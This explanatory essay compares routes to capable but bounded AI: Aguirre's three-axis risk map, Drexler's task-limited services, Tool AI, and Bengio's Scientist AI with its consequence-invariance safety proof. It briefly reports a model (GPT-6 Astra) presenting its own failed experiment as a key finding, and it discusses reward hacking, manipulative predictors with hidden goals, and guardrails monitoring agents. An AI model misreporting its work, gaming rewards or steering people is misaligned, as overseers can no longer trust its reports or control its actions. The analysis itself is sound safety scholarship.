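# Whether capable AI short of superintelligence is a safer route to large benefits

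## What does "capable but not superintelligent" mean?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. Nobody has built it yet. Several of the largest AI companies are working towards it, mostly by trying to build single general systems that can take on any task. They hope such a system will cure diseases, find new sources of energy and speed up all of science. Some researchers propose building many capable systems instead, each deliberately limited and none superintelligent. A hospital might then use one program to read scans and another to propose drug molecules, while its doctors still decide how to treat people.

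Supporters expect capable AI short of superintelligence to deliver most of the benefits without the danger that people lose control of a machine that outthinks them. Critics reply that limited systems would deliver less, cause catastrophes of their own, or not stay limited for long. The two sides disagree partly because they often mean different things by "AGI" and "superintelligence".

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

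Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. Its makers train it by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score on the task, and they have to train it again before it can do anything else. Narrow AI can still be very capable. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building smarter-than-human general systems, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that engineers could probably devise a score for almost any clear-cut human task and train a narrow system to beat people at it. He distinguishes these systems by their predictable scope. For example, a top chess program only plays chess, even though it makes moves that no grandmaster foresees.

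The language models behind products such as ChatGPT are general-purpose. Predicting text well requires so many skills that training on text gave these models abilities their developers did not foresee.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Aguirre argues that there is no single "human level" of ability, because people differ enormously at any given task and a machine can be far better than them at arithmetic but worse at something else. He uses grades instead. A "human-competitive" system handles a broad range of tasks about as well as a typical professional. An "expert-competitive" system does most tasks at expert level but with limited independence. "Full" AGI, a standard no living person meets, does essentially everything at or above the level of the top experts, unaided, and learns new skills as it goes.

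Others define AGI differently. Aguirre notes that leaked documents reportedly showed a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defining AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, was saying AGI had arrived. Two months later, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A proposal to "stop before AGI" is therefore incomplete until its author defines AGI, because on the loosest definitions AGI already exists.

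Superintelligence is a higher level of capability, which Aguirre measures against humanity's combined expertise rather than the best individual's. At a minimum, he pictures a great many AGIs, each well beyond the top human expert, with vast memories and excellent coordination, all running at 100 times human speed.

A *bounded system* is a capable AI that its makers deliberately keep below superintelligence by limiting its skill, its breadth or its freedom to act. A model that falls short only because nobody yet knows how to improve it is not bounded, and its next version may be superintelligent. A bounded system can still outperform humans at some tasks; for example, a program that predicts the weather better than any meteorologist is bounded if weather is all it can do.

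### Speed, numbers and depth

Limiting a system is harder than it sounds, because a system can be superintelligent in more than one way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

*Speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a simulated human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. *Collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform anything that exists now across many general fields. Companies and the scientific community are weak versions of this. *Quality* superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. Chimpanzees, for example, could not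 learn calculus even if they had more time or worked in larger groups.

If a developer caps each system's skill at the level of a good human expert, that rules out quality superintelligence but still allows speed and collective superintelligence. At 100 times human speed, such a system would do nearly two years of an expert's work in a week, and the developer could run ten thousand copies of it. Limiting only speed would still allow any number of copies, and limiting only copies would still allow a single system that thinks far better than any human. Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so leaving even one form unrestricted could eventually lead to all three.

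Aguirre's plan caps both the computation that goes into an AI system and how fast the system computes. These caps affect depth and speed. Whether they also limit a large group of modest systems depends on whether regulators count the group as one system.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Bostrom's forms describe the thing to avoid. For describing everything short of it, Aguirre offers a more practical map with three axes. Autonomy is how far a system acts without human input or oversight. Generality is how many kinds of task it covers and how well it adapts to new ones. Intelligence is how competent it is at the tasks it does. (The initials spell AGI, and he suggests reading the term that way.)

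Aguirre claims that AI is most dangerous when its intelligence, generality and autonomy are all high, because people then lose the means to control it. High intelligence makes a system competent enough to carry out a plan, high generality leaves no field in which people keep an obvious advantage, and high autonomy means no one has to approve the next step. If any one of the three is missing, people keep some control. The same combination makes humans so effective, and Aguirre expects it to let machines replace people wholesale instead of helping them.

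Four familiar kinds of system show how the map works. The placings are rough, and the last two would have looked different in 2023.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Low: chooses moves, does nothing outside the game | Very low | Superhuman |
| Protein-structure predictor | Very low: returns a prediction to a scientist | Low | Superhuman |
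| Chatbot | Low: answers, and the user acts | High | High but uneven |
| Software agent | High: writes, runs and repairs code for hours | Fairly high | High but uneven |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is a clear case of AI that is capable but not superintelligent. It has changed biology while doing one narrow task, and Aguirre estimates that it took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4.

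The last two rows are harder to separate because they can describe the same model. An agent is an AI that pursues a goal over many steps without needing approval for each one. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by adding software that lets it run programs, browse the web and see the results. A system's position on the map therefore depends on the model, the software around it and its permissions, and can change in an afternoon without any new training. Unreliability long held agents back. Aguirre points out that if each step of a 20-step job goes right 97% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about half the time. Reducing errors makes a system more competent and also makes people willing to let it work unsupervised. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one axis tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and very capable system that nobody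 can easily turn into an agent.

Aguirre makes a more serious concession when he writes that an AI with expert knowledge of viruses probably belongs in a stricter regulatory tier, even if it is narrow and passive. The three-axis argument is about systems that escape human control, and a person who wants to cause harm needs far less than a system that combines all three properties. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, but he claims only that tools like the chainsaw are not *inherently* unsafe. The map is therefore a decent guide to the risk of losing control but a poor guide to misuse.

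### Where the systems of late 2026 lie

When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, he could write that only humans combined all three properties and that machines lagged most in autonomy. The leading models have since come much closer to combining all three, though progress has been uneven.

AI models have advanced furthest in mathematics. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that would take excellent mathematicians substantial time if they could solve them at all, and credits the model with helping to settle long-open questions. It is hard to imagine any one person matching that score. But Astra did not lead in software engineering. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also publishes versions for particular fields. Lee reported in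 *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Games show the same unevenness. Narrow programs have played chess better than any human for decades, but the most capable general models of 2026 still do worse than experts at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which players build a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best general models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best of them won 20% of runs, against an estimated 85% for top human players.

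None of this shows how such systems do at ordinary professional work, where tasks are vague and have no answer key. Epoch tried to find out by giving models its own staff's work. In the October round, according to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt, and no human help. This design tests the three axes of Aguirre's map together, because the tasks vary, the standard is a professional's, and the models work without help.

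*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that satisfied 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models under study so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that calls for judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer drew a simple one.

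In November, Epoch again tested six models on its own work, this time including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index.

This evidence comes from a handful of tasks at one small organisation, whose standards may be unusually high. Epoch also removes tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops solved tasks will keep showing failures even as AI takes over more of the work. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to AI in an earlier trial, it failed every task, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

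AI agents score lower on paid freelance work, but their scores there are also rising. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI's project at least as good as a paid professional's, across fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic has since replaced twice.

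Late-2026 AI systems are capable but not superintelligent. They are superhuman in parts of mathematics and strong at well-specified technical work, but still worse than a good employee at work that depends on judgement. Their makers mostly did not aim for this level and are trying to surpass it. Outsiders are finding it harder to tell exactly how capable the systems are. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude for the evaluation group METR that the abilities most useful for building better AI are also getting harder to measure.

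### Safer, useful enough, and possible to stop at

People who argue for bounded systems often conflate three claims: that such systems are safer than a superintelligence, that they are useful enough to settle for, and that the world could stop there. Aguirre holds all three, with different degrees of confidence, and his essay shows how little each one supports the others.

He calls the risks of Tool AI (AI built to extend what people can do while people keep the important decisions) "probably, in principle" manageable, at least while the tools remain about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The systems of late 2026 are already more powerful than that.

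He is much bolder about usefulness, writing that by forgoing superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could by themselves power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. He also accepts that cures for disease would come later, and calls this a real loss. How much we would lose is a question about medicine and economics, and a proof that bounded systems are perfectly safe would not help to answer it.

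Stopping short of superintelligence depends on politics and enforcement. Aguirre thinks a limit on computation is feasible now because only a few companies make the specialised chips, but he expects it to get harder to maintain as hardware becomes cheaper and algorithms improve. A bounded system could be safe and useful but last only until a competitor removed the bounds. Governments could also agree on a limit and enforce it for decades, but set it too high to stop a small group from making a weapon with a narrow tool.

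## How could many task-limited AI services replace one general system?

A society that wants cures, bridges and translations needs AI for thousands of jobs, and a system like AlphaFold does only one. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed covering those jobs with many separate AI services instead of one general system. Some of the services would build new ones as people needed them. He developed this model, which he calls *comprehensive AI services*, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His short paper *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) explains how to keep unneeded knowledge out of powerful systems. His book-length *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes the whole model.

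In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo sees a parallel between Drexler's proposal for AI services and Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. There, Drexler argued for factories that build things with atomic precision rather than tiny machines that copy themselves.

### What a service is

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. It delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Translation is the standard example. The system receives a text, returns it in another language, and the task is finished. In a talk, Drexler (2018) described a translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. The translator might need a great deal of knowledge, since a chemistry book is hard to translate without some chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to produce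 the translation.

Some services are agents. A self-driving car, for example, plans and acts, but its task ends when the passenger gets out. Drexler argues against what he calls an AGI agent, a single system that can do everything, rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world.

No single service needs every skill, as long as people can get a new skill when they want one. Drexler therefore locates generality in the capacity to develop new services. In the talk, he says that "comprehensive" fills the role that "general" has in AGI. He pictures a space of all possible tasks, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a patch like a tile. Gaps between the tiles are tasks that no existing service covers. When a request falls in a gap, the services that develop other services build a new one to cover it, which takes longer than using an existing service.

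He also suggests how a system might find the right tile. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, called vectors. Suppose training gave every task and every service a vector in the same space. The system could then compare a task's vector *q* with a service's vector *k* using the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|). The cosine is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 when the task and service are unrelated.

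### Building services without a general agent

The model is based on how people already organise work that is too hard for one person. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, who could all train at the same time because their subjects overlap so little. The managers who coordinate them need to know only a little about each subject. Drexler expects AI systems to divide labour for the same reasons, and he considers splitting a large task into smaller ones to be a specialised service too.

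He then separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he solves hard problems. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he would still be an expert. Software developers can routinely separate learning from competence by training a system, freezing it and releasing it. For example, a central developer can use experience from every self-driving car to train and test the next version, while the cars on the road stay unchanged. The 2015 paper also requires every task to start from the same saved state, so that a service carries nothing over from one client to the next.

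Limiting what each service knows is harder. Drexler takes a deliberately bad case, in which developers have an AI that is very good at improving AI systems but cannot tell what is inside it. They ask it for the smallest system that can still learn to pass a broad range of tests. "Smallest" means having the minimum description length (the MDL of the title), which is roughly the fewest bits that suffice to specify the system. In simplified form, the operation is:

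Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum length)) → distilled AI

The first term is the system that does the work, the second is the system it works on, and the third is the score. The compression keeps the ability to learn and discards facts, because facts take up space and can be learned later. The result is like an infant, who can learn any language but does not know one yet. Developers then teach each copy a single subject and record what they taught it. They can compress the specialist again, this time removing its ability to learn.

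Some of the resulting limits are firm. A system with no exposure to Chinese cannot guess its vocabulary, and a system cannot plan in detail how to act in the world without facts about the world. But Drexler concedes that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" what a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge. By 2019 he relied less on keeping systems ignorant. Good translation requires broad knowledge, and he argued that developers could restrict a system to a narrow task without restricting what it knows.

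The last part of the mechanism is the automation of AI research itself. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines, which in turn design even better ones. Later writers mostly pictured one agent rewriting itself. Drexler replies that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and that none of them requires universal competence. AI can take over these tasks one by one, each speeding up the others, so that the technology improves without any system improving itself.

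People would not have to slow the research down, he argues, because they can set its goals, judge its results and step in when something looks wrong without taking part in every step. Competition would also keep components limited to their tasks, since a design that spends computation on anything else will lose to one that does not. Optimised components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". That argument applies to wasteful behaviour, but not to harmful behaviour that happens to improve a system's score.

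### Designing a bridge

The appendix to the 2015 paper describes an engineering system made of such parts, and the 2019 report develops it further. Suppose a city used such a system to design a bridge.

| Stage | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Discuss the project in ordinary language and sketches | What the bridge is for and what it may cost |
| Specification | Turn the brief into loads, spans and clearances, and flag contradictions | Which requirement gives way |
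| Design | Generate candidates, simulate them, score them and try again | Usually nothing |
| Review | Search for ways the bridge could fail and for side effects people would object to | Which objections matter |
| Choice | Present several designs with their costs, benefits and risks | Which one to build, if any |
| Use | Monitor the finished bridge and report surprises | Whether to repair, alter or close it |

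The service that talks to the city's staff can interpret their language and sketches, but it does no engineering. The design services use knowledge of steel and wind, and don't need information about who is on the council. A separate curator stores good new designs in a catalogue, so the whole system accumulates experience, but only about engineering.

At the choice stage, a system scored on results has an incentive to oversell the design it favours. Let *p* be the probability that the city accepts a proposal and *V* the expected value of the bridge if it does. A system that maximises *p* × *V* can raise its score by persuading people, which increases *p*. Drexler would score the system on *V* alone, so that persuasion doesn't raise its score. He admits that the market may still reward the more persuasive product.

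In medical research, too, different services would propose a vaccine, plan experiments and analyse the data, while people decided which projects to fund and whether to test the vaccine on animals and then on patients. The law already requires much of this oversight, so Drexler counts it as part of the job rather than a delay. Nobody would tell one system to "cure cancer", an instruction that in a well-known thought experiment leads a superintelligence to kidnap people for its trials.

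### What the model does not limit

Drexler expects AI services eventually to cover every human task at a superintelligent level, so his proposal is not a modest alternative to superintelligence. He writes in one chapter title that automating research "provides the most direct path to an intelligence explosion", and he sees no obvious limit to how fast AI could then develop. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* presents its core idea as a claim about how general intelligence will arrive.

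The model therefore limits the agency and scope of each part much more than the capability of the whole. That helps if the danger is a single system with its own aims, but not if the danger is how much capability exists in the world and who can use it, because Drexler expects a great deal of capability, possibly soon. He writes that services could empower bad actors, make dangerous agents easier to build and produce seductive products that harm their users. In his talk, he called an AI attempt to take over the world unlikely but worth worrying about, and said that what scared him was AI amplifying the purposes of bad actors. In his 2019 review of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly concluded that services might be safer and easier to control, but that people could still misuse them.

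### Would one general system do better?

Like Drexler, Ngo expected AI services to be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, and thought a superintelligence made of services much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified one. But he doubted whether services could compete with a unified agent, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something as good.

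Ngo argues in part that many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his review, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how to divide that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. He accepts that a capable AI may contain modules, but argues that people are not clever enough to choose the best ones, and that systems trained as a single piece were already outperforming systems with hand-designed parts.

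Drexler replies that a unified system only looks simpler, because it has to do all the same work and hides how that work is organised. He cites a translation system in which a managing network passed fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised without being told what to specialise in. This is good evidence that dividing labour is efficient, but weak evidence that it produces services people can understand. By Drexler's own account, the experts divided the work in "peculiar" ways, and they did so inside one system, so Ngo could have used the same example.

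Ngo also argued that people use largely the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build those once, in a system that can pick up a new task quickly without retraining. He thought such a system would be the sort of AGI that people worry about. Drexler took the opposite view in 2019, writing that "Generality is a challenge, not a default." He found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge.

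Ngo and Drexler also disagree about people's place in the system. Ngo sees no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategy or on how another AI carries it out. Companies might then join their narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and thinks it more relevant than other threats. Even before that, something has to combine the services for each new job. A system able to do this for any task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out plans over long periods, which brings it close to the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

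Drexler answers that speed matters in missile defence and financial trading but much less in strategy. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and that leaders will want to make the choice themselves. This is convincing about the person at the top but less so about everyone below, since a leader who guards her own authority may be happy to automate her managers' decisions.

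Drexler thinks the practical incentives to build general agents are weak, because services could deliver the same value. But he concedes that so many people want AGI that somebody will probably build it anyway unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that powerful services will come first and that defenders will use them to prepare.

Critics questioned why there should be any interval between the arrival of these services and the arrival of agents. Somebody could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, give both internet access, and have an agent almost as soon as the services existed. People could read the plan before the second service acted on it, which they could not do with an opaque agent, but anyone in a hurry could skip that step.

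### The services model after large language models

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the 2019 report came out. Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. He thought its abstract model still fitted well, but he had not anticipated language models. He had imagined a specialised system behind each specialised service, but now a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services, but thought it did not settle the matter. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought.

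His defence was that generality makes specialisation easier. A developer can fit one general model to a particular job with some extra training or just written instructions. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an organised set of task-focused ones.

By late 2026, Ngo had clearly been more accurate than Drexler about how developers would build AI. Most services run on general models. The models that Epoch tested on its own staff's work have the breadth that Drexler found hard to imagine in one system. The 2015 paper described empty learners, each taught one audited subject, but companies do not build their leading models that way. Developers still use separate specialist systems for tasks unusual enough to justify them, such as predicting protein structures and playing chess.

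Other parts of Drexler's account still hold. Companies still train a model, release a fixed version and later replace it, so learning and competence remain largely separate. They are also automating AI research piece by piece, rather than through a single agent that rewrites itself. And they sell AI mostly as help with particular jobs, as Drexler described.

Drexler claimed that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value", but companies now compete to sell agents that work on software for hours. He could fairly call these agents services, because each job has an end. However, the systems doing the work are general, and their limits now come from the jobs and permissions they are given.

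Running task-limited services on general models weakens Drexler's safety argument more than his forecast. In 2019 he wrote that skills far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", giving the example of a translation system that could not steer a vehicle. Translation networks of that time also could not write malicious code, whatever the input. A translation service that runs on a general model may well be able to, so its developer has to rely on training, instructions and filters to prevent it.

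## Can an AI that advises or predicts, but does not act, do the job?

Drexler's AI services each have a limited purpose. Another approach lets an AI consider any question but gives it no power to act on the answer. People read its advice and decide what to do. If this works, a very capable AI could help scientists cure diseases without having the means to escape their control.

### From Google Maps to Tool AI

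Holden Karnofsky made an influential early case for this approach while helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend a charity that wanted to make superintelligence safe by giving it the right goals. He put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90%, even if 100 brilliant experts had checked the argument for such a system's safety, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

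Holden Karnofsky suggested building AI that is more like Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes. It scores the possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver ask for another. It has no goal that depends on the driver taking its advice, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both use the data they have to calculate which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays the action, its likely results and some alternatives. Programmers can usually write the calculation step without the execution step, so he thought AGI should by default be a tool. He also distinguished tools from "oracles", which other researchers pictured as confined agents with their own goals.

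A tool might need more data to answer well, and collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky would have the tool explain what data it needed and why, and would let it collect data unsupervised only after experience showed this was safe. If programmers used a tool to improve itself, they could stop after a set number of rounds and keep the improved tool.

His separation of calculating from acting suits programs that people write line by line. Nobody writes the inside of a neural network that way, so it is hard to check that it only calculates. But a language model only produces text until somebody connects it to other software, so people can still separate advice from action by controlling those connections.

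Aguirre's version of Tool AI allows some action. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he asks that people stay closely involved and never hand over the key decisions. Where a system does act alone, he wants its makers to guarantee the limits of what it can do. The guarantee would state the probability that something goes wrong and give a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. The best reason to believe one would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. When he wrote, such proofs were practical only for short programs and simple properties. AI has since become much better at mathematics, which helps with the proofs but less with defining "under human control" mathematically.

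Aguirre would also build large systems from AI and ordinary software components, so that people can monitor how the components work together. A few components might be opaque, but none would be close to AGI. Only the whole system would be both very general and very capable. This resembles Drexler's model, except that Aguirre makes human oversight a condition of building the system.

The Tool AI scenario in the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (2025) explores whether narrow AI could deliver many of the benefits that people hope to get from AGI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing researchers and policymakers, and Aguirre contributed. In the scenario, which runs to 2035, developers scale up systems that assist people rather than systems that act alone. These tools are advanced, controllable and often narrow, and they speed up progress while people keep making the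 judgements. A companion scenario imagines decentralised technology with an emphasis on defence. Erkers discussed how the two might be combined, and how much speed might be lost to safety, on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The Foresight Institute offers both scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions. They make a Tool AI world easier to picture but are not evidence that it is likely.

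### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more technical proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's training methods can give AI goals that nobody intended. A model that learns to imitate human writing also learns from people who were lying, selling something or protecting themselves. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, can teach it to pursue the reward in ways its developers did not want.

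The Scientist AI proposal describes dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, "affordances" (ways of affecting the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and its only affordance would be to report probabilities.

The design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data, each with a probability. An *inference machine* then answers questions by combining those theories. For a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, it estimates

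P(*Y* given *X*) = sum over all theories *T* of P(*T* given the data) × P(*Y* given *X* and *T*)

Suppose a small trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure. The world model assigns a 70% probability to the theory that the drug works and 30% to the theory that the result was luck. A larger trial would succeed 90% of the time if the drug works and 10% if it does not. The inference machine therefore gives the larger trial a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% chance of success. This calculation includes both theories instead of assuming that the more likely one is true. The machine's answers should also be *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 66% chance happen about 66% of the time.

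Given the data and a starting set of beliefs, each question has only one correct probability. An ideal Scientist AI would give that probability, so it could not choose an answer to please or manipulate someone. A real one would only approximate it, but Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computation. They argue that the system would therefore become safer as it became more powerful, whereas agents become more dangerous.

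Bengio and colleagues give it three uses:

- **Science.** It could propose theories and help researchers choose which experiment would best tell them apart.
- **Guarding agents.** It could estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.
- **Safety research.** It could help people to build smarter AI, including superintelligence, without relying on agents that might have goals of their own.

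The last of these makes clear that Bengio wants to limit agency, not capability. A Scientist AI could in principle predict far better than any human expert in nearly every field, which would make its thinking superintelligent. It is a bounded system only because it has so little freedom to act. If it worked, it would show that great capability can be safe without agency, but not that moderate capability is safe.

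### The safety argument of July 2026

Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is developing the idea. In July 2026 it published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical argument for the safety of the part that makes predictions. The paper proposes that, before training, software would rewrite every source in the data as either a fact or a claim. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. For example, the software would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor then has to explain why people made each claim, and one explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true. Users can therefore ask what is true, and not just what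 a person would say.

The predictor can answer directly, or it can first use the Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a possible proof. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and people can inspect them all. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise that probability too much, the system withholds it.

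LawZero's central rule is that training must never favour a predictor because of the effects of its predictions. If a developer released several versions and kept the one that proved most accurate, a version that nudged people into behaving predictably would do well, and the developer would unintentionally select for manipulation. The rule forbids this kind of selection. Training uses a fixed set of data, and later events can enter only the data for a future version.

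Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariance* and define it by symmetry. Training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of future events that are equally likely given the past, such as heads and tails. In their example, a number moves left or right at random, and published predictions can influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would steer it towards −5. It could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero in place. The symmetry therefore rules out many hidden goals but not all.

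The main result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm beyond an agreed limit even behind the guardrail. Sort all possible predictors into bands by how far they are from the ideal answers. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then at every step of training,

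P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

The proof takes a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm, and that *R* is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

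That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. Mistakes in neural networks often share a cause. A predictor that underestimates the harm done by flattery could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful mistakes barely affect the training score.

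| What has to be true | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Software can reliably separate facts from claims | A list of requirements, but no finished method |
| The predictor learns what is true even in fields where its data are nearly all claims | Informal arguments about language and causes |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error | A geometric argument, which experiments could refute but not prove |
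| Training does not concentrate on the dangerous ones | The ban on rewarding consequences, though accidental links remain possible |
| Answers that each pass the guardrail do not add up to serious harm | An assumption to check for each use |

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself is misaligned, not misuse, honest mistakes, groups of predictors or agents built on top of one. It also measures risk by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data, so the guardrail may miss a hazard if the data give no hint of it. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Nobody can confirm that until someone trains a large Scientist AI and compares it with the best ordinary models.

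### Would agents outcompete tools?

Even a perfectly safe AI adviser would be little help if everyone preferred agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern predicts that people will prefer agents because agents are more useful and learn better.

An AI that only advises may be less useful because people take time to decide. If human decisions take up half of a process's time, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. The faster the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. People may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later the humans mainly chose among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own errors, including clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that customers rarely want advice for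 its own sake; they want a result, such as reaching their destination.

A less obvious argument for agents is that they can learn better than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose just to answer questions. It can also choose which data to study, how long to think and what to try next. Such choices are valuable in medical research, where a trial that can stop as soon as the results are clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size needs.

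But Gwern counts a lot as action, including how a neural network selects which parts of a sentence to focus on. Language models do this and are still tools in Karnofsky's sense. A Scientist AI could also select which explanations to consider and recommend experiments for people to run. It would mainly lose the chance to learn directly from its own successes and failures in the world. That makes learning slower, but it does not show that a system has to act to be intelligent.

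The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different account of where a model's intelligence comes from in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory. In a reply to Gwern, he agreed that companies would build useful agents and that people need not approve every step, but he expected agents and tools to specialise rather than compete. He thought it would be very hard to find a better way of turning computation into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5 went into building the predictor, which a light "adapter" then turned into a chatbot.

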